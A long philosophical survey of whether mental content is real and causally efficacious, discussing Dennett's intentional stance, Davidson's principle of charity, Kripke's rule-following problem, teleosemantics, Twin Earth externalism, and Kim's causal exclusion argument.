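Dennett offers a case between dots and people, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Mathematicians have proved that these cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. A person could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, but someone who recognised it as a chess player could make a good guess in their head.

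Two different patterns can fit the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as noise, as Brown did when Ella ordered lobster instead of the steak he expected. If both predict her behavior equally well over the long run, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. Brown and Jones make conflicting predictions about Ella, whereas Davidson compared rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which never disagree about whether water will freeze.

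Many people will find this hard to accept, since it seems that Ella either intended to kill herself or did not. Fodor holds that there is a fact about which structures were in her brain, and that a good enough instrument could find it. Dennett agrees that a close look at her brain might have favoured Brown's prediction, but he says that looking that closely means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

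### How much does a thermostat believe?

We might say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. But he admits that "the room is too cold" is too specific a belief to attribute to it, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. At most, it believes that something is too high or too low.

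Dennett then imagines engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel and finds the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat. Dennett holds that a thermostat and a person differ enormously, but only in degree, and that there is no point at which real belief begins.

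No simple mechanism could do everything the improved thermostat does, so we can still learn something about what is inside it from a test based on behaviour. This argument is less persuasive for the original thermostat. Engineers can predict it from its design, so the intentional stance adds almost nothing to what they already know, and Dennett excluded the lectern for the same reason. He could reply that the thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs, but someone who thinks it has none will take this as evidence that predictability is the wrong test.

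### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that behaves intelligently but has a very simple mechanism. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

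The machine will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He would still call Martians intelligent if their mental processes turned out to be quite different from ours. His argument needs only one kind of process that produces the right behaviour without intelligence. His target is a behaviourist definition of intelligence, but the machine is also a problem for Dennett, because we could predict its replies by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, even though it doesn't seem to have any beliefs.

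Dennett answers that looking things up can be intelligent, as when navigators use tables that someone worked out in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night preparing witty replies, they would still have been his. This is true, but Wilde would have prepared them himself, whereas Block's machine did not prepare the replies in its table. Dennett concedes that we might inspect the machine and still be unsure who the intelligent agent was. To find out, we would have to learn how the table came to exist, and we cannot learn that from the machine's conversation.

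Dennett also answers that nobody could build the machine. If each of the judge's first twenty remarks could be any of a million sentences, the table would have to cover 10¹²⁰ sequences of remarks, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He compares the machine to a cow that gives birth to an exact replica of a shark. Biologists don't need to decide whether the offspring would really be a shark. In our world, he says, only a thinking agent will ever hold such a conversation.

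That is a good defence of the intentional stance as a way of finding believers. But Dennett's 1981 claim was about what being a believer consists in, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to it. Dennett responds that he doesn't believe in essences. Physicists first identified magnets by their attraction to iron, then found an internal structure that goes with it, and they don't care what to call an imaginary object that has only one of the two. He also agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust could not have beliefs. By 1994, then, he was using predictable behaviour to identify believers and expecting the right kind of internal structure to come with it. This is easier to defend than the claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer.

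### Are beliefs causes?

In work he collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett said beliefs are like centres of gravity. We can predict that a bus will tip over when its centre of gravity is no longer above the area between its wheels, but the centre of gravity is a mathematical point and doesn't push anything. Dennett called beliefs "abstracta", in contrast with "illata", the things that scientists posit as concrete parts of the world, such as electrons. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, reads the book as accepting that beliefs are not real causes of behaviour.

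Stich had already charged Dennett with instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for making predictions and need not describe what exists. Dennett had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Dennett argued that people with the same belief may have no internal state in common. In his example, Jacques shoots a man in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, but they learned of it in very different ways and will respond differently. Stich replied that their internal states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

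His best argument starts from a concession by Dennett, who had said that we might discover that some "people" are puppets controlled by Martians, and that this would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But we could still predict the puppets' behaviour just as well from the intentional stance. If the discovery should change our minds, then what we mean by "belief" depends partly on what causes the behaviour. Dennett could reply that the beliefs belong to the Martians, as the intelligence of Block's machine belongs to its programmers. But then we would have to know what causes the behaviour before we could say whose beliefs they are.

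Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought it implied that beliefs have no causal powers. Dennett replied in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by there can read it. The sign's colour and lettering matter less than whether passers-by can understand it. According to Eronen, Dennett said in 2000 that we need a concept of causation broad enough to include both beliefs and centres of gravity.

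Critics found this position unstable. If beliefs do nothing, it is hard to see why we should call them real, but if they cause behaviour, they look more like the internal states Dennett wanted to avoid relying on. A pattern can also predict behaviour without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing one. The footnote mentions testing a pattern by changing one thing and seeing what else changes, which would rule out the barometer as a cause of the storm. But Eronen objects that Dennett never connected this idea to a theory of causation, and sets out to supply one.

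Another problem is what the cause would be. Dennett had described his account as a kind of logical behaviourism, on which attributing beliefs to someone describes how she is disposed to behave. The behaviourist philosopher Gilbert Ryle said that calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily and does not name a cause of its breaking. If believing that it will rain is similar, the belief can't cause the commuter to pick up her umbrella. Ella's case is harder still, because if Brown's and Jones's interpretations are equally good, the footnote seems to imply that both have found causal powers, although on one interpretation she intended to kill herself and on the other she did not.

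## In what sense are attributions of content normative?

Someone who follows Dennett's strategy predicts what the commuter will do by working out what she ought to believe and want. Attributing a belief to her then looks more like applying a standard to her behaviour than naming a cause of it. Many philosophers say that content is normative, but they mean different things by this. Davidson and Dennett mean that nobody can interpret a person without assuming that she is largely rational. For Saul Kripke and his followers, the meaning someone gives a word settles how she ought to use it. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that a representation has a function that it can fail to perform. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

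### Must an interpreter assume that people are rational?

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains Davidson's argument with the example of a woman who believes that there is a gun in a desk drawer. We would attribute this belief to her only if we thought she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open and have space inside. If she denied all of this, we would have no reason to say that her belief was about a gun or a drawer. Her actions also have to fit the belief. If she wants the gun and nothing is stopping her, we expect her to open the drawer.

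Suppose her beliefs and actions gradually become less coherent. At first we would call her confused. Later we would be unable to tell what she believed, and eventually we would doubt that she believed anything. Davidson concluded that irrationality is always a lapse within a largely rational pattern.

Philosophers call this demand for coherence, together with Davidson's assumption that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpretation impossible without it, so, as Rawling points out, it has nothing to do with kindness. The assumption that speakers are mostly right is easier to doubt than the demand for coherence. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if it were correct, nobody could raise the sceptical worry that we are wrong about the external world. He thinks the interpreter should start with what the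 speaker perceives and work out her beliefs from that. One could agree with him and still think that a person's beliefs must largely cohere.

Dennett required more rationality of believers than Davidson did. He argued that we can't predict anything from a creature's beliefs unless we assume it also believes what follows from them. Otherwise we could never rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid". He saw that real people fall short of this, but he didn't want to build a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves.

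No finite creature could meet Dennett's ideal. Even checking that a set of beliefs is consistent can take too long. A hundred independent statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

### Mistakes in reasoning

Stich objects that we describe people as irrational all the time, without any difficulty. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut may see an asteroid through the window and forget to allow for its gravity when setting the controls. If "belief" meant the belief of an ideally rational agent, we couldn't say either of these things, and psychologists couldn't describe the mistakes they have found in experiments.

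One of these experiments uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, C, 5 and 4. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. Many people choose E and 5, although nothing on the back of the 5 could break the rule. In 1970 the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason pooled the results of four experiments of this kind. Of 128 participants, 59 made the choice equivalent to E and 5, 42 chose only the equivalent of E, and five got the right answer.

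Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an equally striking mistake in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. It can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If ten women in a hundred like Linda are bank tellers, and nine of those ten are feminists, the probabilities are 10% and 9%. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

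Some of these participants may have understood the question differently from the experimenters. Ludwig gives the example of a card sharp who says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace." Listeners will assume that all the aces have the mark, since the remark would be little use otherwise. Someone who reads the vowel rule the same way has a reason to turn over the 5, because a consonant on the back would now break the rule. But that reading doesn't explain why they leave the 4 alone, since it requires turning over all four cards. Ludwig attributes this to inattention, and notes that people see their mistake when someone explains it.

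His other reply applies even if the mistakes are real. To count a choice as a mistake, the experimenter has to assume that the participant understood the instructions, wanted to get the answer right and pointed to the card she had in mind. So we can identify her error only because most of what she thinks and does makes sense. Ludwig borrows a comparison with eyesight from Ernest Sosa. Human eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard, but it doesn't follow that we can't see. This is a good defence of Davidson, who needs people to be largely rational, but it doesn't support Dennett's ideal.

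The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement, minimal rationality, in 1986. To have beliefs, a creature must draw some of the appropriate conclusions from them, but need not draw them all. He also suggested that there might be creatures who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts this is possible. If someone couldn't see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet", we would have no reason to think she had the concept of "and", so we couldn't credit her with harder inferences that involve it.

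Stich would drop the standard of rationality altogether. In his view, we identify other people's beliefs by comparing those people with ourselves. He imagines two employees who each fail to prevent a disaster. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically implied there would be an explosion, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician later proved a new theorem. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He saw it flash but says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs. We accept Oscar's excuse and suspect Otto of hiding something, because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

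That is closer to what people do than Dennett's ideal is. But Cherniak's proposal can also explain the difference between Oscar and Otto, since Otto missed one of the easiest inferences. Besides, when we compare others with ourselves, we find them largely coherent, because we are largely coherent ourselves. The experiments therefore rule out perfect rationality as a condition of having beliefs, but not a modest amount of coherence.

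### Fodor and Lepore's attack on interpretationism

Dennett recognised two ways of interpreting someone. An interpreter can attribute the attitudes the person ought to have, or project herself into that person's position and attribute the attitudes she would have there. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that neither gives us reason to think that beliefs are partly a matter of interpretation.

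According to the projective account, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, he means roughly that John is in a state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining". Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father discussing a difficult philosophical distinction and thinks that his father must have beliefs about it that the child could not express. This seems true, but it is a contradiction on the projective account, which implies that the child can attribute only beliefs he could express. What someone can believe surely doesn't depend on what somebody else can say. The example is also awkward for Stich, who thinks we pick out a belief by a sentence that we might say ourselves. Even if the projective account were correct, there would still be a fact about whether John was in the relevant state.

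Against the normative account, Fodor and Lepore argue that we can predict what people will do without assuming that they are rational. If we have often played chess against someone, we may know that he always falls for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. We can also predict that our friends will see the Moon as larger when it is near the horizon, although psychologists don't know whether anything like inference produces the illusion. All we need is a reliable connection, rational or not, between one mental state and another, or between a mental state and behaviour.

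They add that a creature's beliefs would still help us predict its behaviour even if it drew the obvious conclusion from them only 87% of the time. People may be that rational. If so, the assumption that they are rational is true, and it gives us no reason to think of beliefs as useful fictions.

Dennett also argued from evolution, claiming that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replies that it favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats everything similar as poisonous will make many mistakes, but it may live longer. Fodor and Lepore point out that even if our ancestors survived because their beliefs were true, that would be a fact about our ancestors, and would not show that attributing content involves an element of interpretation.

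Even if most beliefs are true by definition, that doesn't show that representation requires truth. Fodor and Lepore argue that we might then have "shmeliefs", which would represent the world and do everything else that beliefs do, but could be mostly false.

Fodor and Lepore are right about prediction, but Davidson's argument is about attribution. To predict that your opponent will fall for the fork, you have to know that he wants to keep his pieces and hasn't noticed the threat. You learned that by making sense of his other moves. Fodor and Lepore say that this background of rationality needs an argument, and the example of the gun in the drawer is one. But Davidson can't conclude from it that beliefs are any less real.

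### Does meaning something create an obligation?

Kripke's argument, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, starts with a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has misunderstood her own past use of "+". Perhaps she always used it to mean a different function, "quus":

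*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Her past answers don't show whether she meant plus or quus, because both give the same result for every sum she has done, such as 50 for 20 and 30. Remembering a general rule she learned, such as counting the items in two heaps together, doesn't show it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Kripke thought the suggestion that she meant quus was crazy, but he wanted to know what fact about her made it false.

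An obvious candidate is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. One problem is that some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so her dispositions don't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Another is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 115. If whatever she is disposed to say determines what she means, then 115 is correct for the function she means, and she hasn't made a mistake. Kripke also objected more generally that dispositions concern what she will say, while meaning concerns what she should say.

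Paul Boghossian gave a short argument for the same conclusion. If "green" means green, then the word applies correctly to something only if that thing is green. So, he argues, a fact about meaning implies a whole set of facts about how a speaker ought to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) examines this argument in detail.

Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. In their view, calling one use of a word correct and another incorrect may just sort the uses into two groups, such as true and false, without requiring anyone to produce the true ones. For example, a teacher who writes a multiple-choice question needs some incorrect answers. If she offers 115 as an option for 68 + 57, that answer is incorrect, but she has done nothing she ought not to have done.

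The obligation would also be hard to state exactly. Nobody could have a duty to call every green thing "green", since there are too many. Some philosophers say that a speaker may apply the word to something if and only if it is green, a rule that people can at least follow. But a liar who calls a red car green seems to use "green" with its ordinary meaning. Daniel Whiting thinks the liar has an obligation to use the word correctly, which other considerations can outweigh. Hattiangadi objects that a real obligation doesn't disappear just because people would rather ignore it. When neither a speaker nor her audience cares whether she is telling the truth, she doesn't seem to have any obligation to apply "green" correctly. Whiting answers that she still violates an obligation if she misapplies the word, though not a serious one.

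Hattiangadi's side has the stronger argument, because there is a simpler explanation of why we usually ought to use words correctly. We want other people to understand and believe us. Similarly, the commuter who wants to stay dry ought to take an umbrella if it is raining, but that doesn't make rain normative. The example of the woman who forgets to carry doesn't support Kripke either, because it shows only that a theory of meaning has to allow for mistakes, and a mistake need not breach an obligation.

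The argument about thoughts is similar. In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss say that the connection between content and correctness is "normatively innocent". Their opponents usually reply that a person ought to believe only what is true. That may be so, but someone wondering whether it will rain can't follow this advice until she has made up her mind about the rain. Even if there is such an obligation, it seems to come with believing, not with content. She might only suppose that it will rain, in order to plan for the worst. Her supposition would have the same content as the belief, but she would have done nothing wrong if the day stayed dry. Garcia Carpintero agrees that merely predicating something of an object gives nobody a reason to act, and looks for the obligation in asserting or judging.

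Boghossian answers that understanding content requires understanding belief. But even if it does, the obligations that go with belief need not belong to content. So Kripke's problem about which facts make it true that someone means plus is real, but he and his followers haven't shown that those facts include obligations.

### What is the frog's state supposed to represent?

Smoke means that there is a fire only if there is one, but thoughts can be false. That is why the wall under the red lamp was a problem for the theory that a state represents whatever causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave this problem its best-known name, the disjunction problem, in 1984.

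Dretske and Millikan both try to solve it by appealing to functions. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit doesn't indicate that anyone is at the door, but it is supposed to, because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske wanted to find functions of this kind that don't depend on anyone's purposes. Millikan finds them in natural selection, as with the bee's dance. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping blood is how hearts helped our ancestors survive.

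*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) uses as its test case a frog with a state in its visual system that makes it snap at flies. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies to eat. If an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past the frog, the same state occurs, and the frog swallows the pellet. Because the state is for catching flies and no fly is there, it misrepresents the pellet. This account explains how a frog can make a mistake without assuming that anything in the frog understands what a fly is.

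But natural selection doesn't seem to determine which of the contents Egan listed for the frog is the right one. Flies, food and small dark moving things were usually the same objects in the frog's evolutionary past, so the state helped frogs catch all three. If the state represents a fly or food, it is wrong about the pellet. If it represents a small dark moving thing, it is right, and any error comes later in the process.

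Dennett thinks the more cautious description can leave out what a mechanism is for. Many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. Valentino Braitenberg noticed that before there were churches and bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. So the mechanism's purpose is to detect that something is looking at you, and a symmetrical pattern on a wall sets off a false alarm. But the animal looking at you might be a predator, a rival or a mate, and Dennett doubts that anything settles which of these the mechanism represents, or whether it represents all of them.

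Dretske hoped that learning would give a state a single, definite function. While an animal is learning, its experience establishes what the state is for, and later the animal can use that state in error. Dennett repeats Fodor's objection that nothing marks the end of the learning period. If pellets set off the state in a young frog, we have to decide whether the frog is making mistakes or still learning what the state is for. The theory also implies that there are no innate representations, which Dretske was willing to accept.

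Dennett uses a vending machine to argue that we shouldn't expect a definite answer about what a state means. The machine's state Q is triggered by American quarters in the United States and by quarter-balboas in Panama. He asks what Q means the first time someone inserts a quarter-balboa. If a Panamanian soft-drink company chose the machine because it accepts those coins, the machine has correctly detected a quarter-balboa. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, its first response means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people start to rely on it. Dennett thinks the same is true of frogs and people, with natural selection in place of the company. When the history supports two descriptions of a state's function equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

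Dennett adds that to identify a natural function, we have to take the intentional stance towards evolution and ask what "Mother Nature" had in mind. Fodor and Lepore reply that we could also tell a story in which a Tree Fairy protects the soil from Father Erosion, but that forests either have the function of preventing erosion or don't, whatever story we tell. This is a good objection to the idea that interpreters create functions, but Dennett doesn't need that idea to say that a function can be indefinite. Fodor and Lepore themselves remark that it is unclear where a mountain ends and a valley begins, and that this doesn't make mountains depend on what we say about them.

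A function is a standard only in a limited sense. When a frog swallows a pellet, its internal state has failed to do what explains why frogs have that state. The frog has not done anything it ought not to have done, just as a heart that stops has not broken a rule. We can describe the failure without mentioning obligations or rationality.

### Which kind of norm would stop content from being a cause?

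If content is normative, this counts against its being a cause only if content consists of obligations, and the arguments for that claim are weak. Drivers slow down because they believe there is a speed limit or fear a fine, not because of the limit itself. Similarly, if meaning plus by "+" consisted in being obliged to answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57, this would not by itself make anyone say "125", and content would not be a cause. But if the obligation merely follows from the meaning, the meaning can still be a cause. A promise to return an umbrella creates an obligation, and it may also cause the umbrella's owner not to buy a new one.

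The requirement of rationality counts against content being a cause only in Dennett's version. If people have to be fairly coherent to have beliefs, their coherence is a fact about them and can have effects like any other fact. Davidson thought this requirement rules out strict laws about the mind, but he still held that beliefs cause actions. Suppose instead, with Dennett, that an interpreter attributes the beliefs a perfectly rational agent would have in the commuter's place, whether or not anything in the commuter corresponds to them. The attribution then describes an ideal that she roughly matches, and an ideal agent's beliefs can't cause her to pick up an umbrella.

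Functions don't pose this threat, since a heart can have the function of pumping blood and also pump it. They raise a different difficulty because they depend on the past. The content of the vending machine's state changed in Panama even though the machine behaved as before.

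## Why might content have no causal power of its own?

A soprano sings a high note and a nearby glass shatters. The glass would have shattered in the same way if the word she sang had meant something else, or nothing. Dretske used this example to separate a cause from its causally relevant properties, the ones on which the effect depends. The singing caused the glass to shatter, and its pitch was causally relevant, but its meaning was not.

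A property may be relevant to one feature of an effect and not to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2023) gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. Its shape affects the shape of the dent and its mass affects the depth, but its colour affects neither. So even if Davidson was right that the commuter's belief causes her to take her umbrella, the belief's content might be as irrelevant to her action as what the soprano's words meant was to the broken glass. Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997) quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window, where it makes no difference to the window that the brick came from Hoboken.

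### Mechanisms respond only to form

One argument that content is idle comes from the computational theory of mind. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, extracts it from a paradox that Block described in 1990:

1. The processes inside a thinking system respond to the form of its representations, not to their meaning.
2. The causally relevant properties of a representation are the ones to which those processes respond.
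3. Therefore, the meaning of a representation is not causally relevant to what the system does.

Socrates stayed in prison because he believed that breaking the laws of Athens would be unjust. If the argument is sound, he stayed because of the form of some symbol in his brain, not because of what the symbol meant.

The conclusion covers every kind of content, but only in minds that work by this kind of computation. The argument's first premise is Fodor's formality condition, and Figdor notes that it needs more support than the fact that form and meaning are different properties. Pitch and loudness are also different properties, yet a glass can respond to both. Fodor compared a symbol's form to the shape of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. Meaning seems different because it involves things outside the head, and another argument starts from that idea.

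### Twin Earth

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a man on Earth who said "water" was talking about H₂O, and his duplicate on Twin Earth was talking about XYZ. Putnam's point was about the meanings of words, and Burge and others extended it to thoughts. If both men are thirsty and reach for a glass, they move in the same way although they are thinking about different liquids.

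Philosophers call the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings externalism. The argument from externalism to idleness is short:

1. The content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings and history, so people with identical brains can have beliefs with different contents.
2. Only intrinsic properties of the brain, those it has whatever its surroundings are like, can be causally relevant to how someone moves.
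3. Therefore, content is not causally relevant to how someone moves.

This argument doesn't assume that the mind is a computer. It also leaves open that the two men's thoughts share some "narrow" content, which depends only on what is in their heads and could cause their arms to move. But it is unclear whether narrow content would be content at all. A good slug works in a vending machine because it has the same size and weight as a quarter. We could say the two share a "narrow value", but that would only be a misleading name for their size and weight.

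Figdor disputes the second premise by arguing that scientists may classify some neural structures partly by the brain's environment. If so, a property that depends on surroundings could still belong to the neural structure that causes behaviour. She concludes only that a computational theory allows content to be a cause. Even this seems optimistic, because the way scientists classify a structure needn't affect what it does. If they call a cell an edge detector partly because of its environment, the cell will still fire in the same way when they stimulate it in a dish.

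Lalor imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants to buy briquets for his grill. Theo couldn't recognise a briquet and doesn't know that briquets are made of compressed coal dust. He finds a dealer in the phone book and buys some. In a community that uses the word "briquets" for something else, an exact duplicate of Theo would come home with that instead. Lalor concludes that the effects Theo's desire can have depend on the society around him.

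That is true of what Theo brings home, but both men might turn the same pages with the same movements of their fingers. So the example doesn't refute the second premise, which is about movements, though it does suggest that movements may be the wrong thing to explain. Some philosophers say that a belief about water is relevant to someone's trying to get water, while the brain state is relevant to the forward movement of an arm. But if reaching counts as trying to get water only because a thought about water caused it, the connection between the thought and the trying may come from how we describe them. It wouldn't show that the content influenced the reaching.

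### One sufficient cause is enough

Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument, which does not depend on where content comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a clash between principles that are each plausible. We can arrange them as an argument:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
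3. No event has a second cause in addition to a sufficient one, unless two independent processes happen to produce it at the same time.
4. A person's actions are not coincidences of that kind.
5. Therefore, no physical event, including the movement of an arm, has a mental cause.

The exception in the third premise is for cases like a house fire started by a dropped match and a lightning strike at the same moment. It would be strange if every action had two separate causes in this way. The usual argument for the second premise is that creatures with different brains can be in the same mental state. A human and a shark may both be hungry for fish, though their neural activity is different, so hunger can't be the same thing as either kind of activity.

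If the argument is sound, a mental property can be a cause only if it is identical to a physical one. *Content and causation* lists the remaining options: mental properties cause nothing, they are identical to physical properties, or every action has two sufficient causes. Kim chose identity. In his view, a person's hunger is one bodily state and a shark's hunger is another, and they share only the concept that applies to both. Each creature's hunger can then be a cause. But if we treat beliefs in the same way, the belief that a building is dangerous may be a different property in each member of Pylyshyn's audience, and then we can't cite one property to explain why they all left.

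The argument also doesn't support the view that syntactic form causes behaviour and content does not. Peg solitaire has the same form whether it is played with pegs or dominoes, so its form is not identical to any property of wood or plastic. If a physical cause rules out content as a cause of behaviour, it also rules out syntactic form.

The problem extends beyond minds to the properties that biologists and geologists study. Hearts pump blood and glaciers carve valleys, but the motions of molecules seem sufficient for both effects, so by the same reasoning these properties would have no causal power. Block also worried that if physics has no lowest level, nothing causes anything, because the causal power at each level would always belong to a lower one. Many philosophers think this shows that one of Kim's premises is false.

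Kim replied that the properties of a whole do not compete with the properties of its parts. Suppose a table weighs 10 kg, with a 6 kg top and a 4 kg pedestal. The table's weight makes a scale read 10 kg, which neither part could do alone. A mental property and its neural basis do compete, he said, because both belong to the same thing. Critics answered that the top and pedestal together make the scale read 10 kg, so by Kim's own principle the table's weight does not cause the reading. This is a good answer, because either the table's weight is not a cause either, or a whole and its parts can both be causes without coincidence. In both cases, the argument gives us no special reason to doubt that content is a cause, though we still need to explain how it could be one.

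### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson's 1970 paper *Mental Events* proposed a way for beliefs to be causes in a physical world. He accepted three principles that seem to conflict. The first is that some mental events cause physical events. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law (one without exceptions) covers them. The third is that there are no strict laws about mental events, because we attribute beliefs by asking what would make a person rational, and nothing in physics corresponds to that requirement.

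Davidson reconciled the principles by holding that every mental event is also a physical event. The commuter's decision to take her umbrella is an event in her brain, and a strict physical law connects it to the movement of her arm. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because no strict law describes events in mental terms.

His critics objected that his view gives mental properties no causal role. If the only strict laws are physical, an event's physical properties seem to account for all its effects, and it seems to make no difference that the event was a decision to take an umbrella.

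Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied on Davidson's behalf in 1987 that the commuter would not have taken the umbrella if the event had not been a decision to take it. We can know this without a strict law, just as we can know that a match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it, even though not every struck match lights. An objector may say that this test is too easy, because her arm would still move if we took away the decision's content but kept all its physical properties. LePore and Loewer accepted this but pointed out that the stricter test also works in reverse. If she had made the same decision with slightly different neurons firing, she would still have taken the umbrella. So the test would make the physical properties irrelevant too, which nobody believes.

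Louise Antony objected that Davidson can't use this defence. She argued that without strict laws about the mind, we can't say what the decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different. That seems too strong, because Davidson ruled out only laws without exceptions. We can still infer what the commuter would probably have done from the rule that people usually do what they have decided to do.

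In 1993 Davidson gave a more radical answer, denying that events cause things in virtue of some of their properties and not others. In his view, "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing an event, and one event causes another however we describe them. So it would make no sense to ask whether the decision moved her arm because of its description in English or in German.

The soprano example is awkward for this reply because it does make sense to ask whether the glass broke because of the pitch of the note or the meaning of the word. She could find out by singing other words at the same pitch. Interventionists base their account of causal relevance on tests like this.

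### Why the brain is wired as it is

Dretske concedes that a belief moves someone's arm only because of its intrinsic physical properties, but he thinks content can explain something else. Moving a computer's mouse is what he calls the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor and doesn't, say, turn off the screen. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he argues that facts about representation can likewise be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it.

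Suppose that as a child the commuter had an internal state that occurred when it was about to rain. Sometimes when it did, she picked up an umbrella and stayed dry, which strengthened the connection between the state and picking up an umbrella. The connection formed because the state indicated rain, and in Dretske's theory that is how the state came to represent rain. Today, neuroscience can explain why her arm moves when she is in the state. What the state represents explains why it causes that movement rather than another.

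Dretske's account seems to avoid Kim's argument, because the brain state and its content explain different things. Content's dependence on history also becomes an advantage, since Dretske is explaining how a brain came to be as it is.

The theory is much less convincing when someone does something new. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a man who believes that you have insulted him might hit you, return the insult, plot your downfall or do nothing. Which he does depends on his other beliefs and desires, which change all the time. Similarly, the commuter's belief that it will rain may lead her to cancel a picnic for the first time. The history that connected the belief to umbrellas doesn't explain why it now has this effect.

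Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a general role in combination with other states, rather than a link to one movement. Ludwig doubts that reward could produce such a role. Reward strengthens the connection between a state and the movement it has just caused, but what a belief should cause depends on its content and on everything else the person believes and wants. So Dretske's account works fairly well for habits, but much of what people do because of their beliefs isn't habitual.

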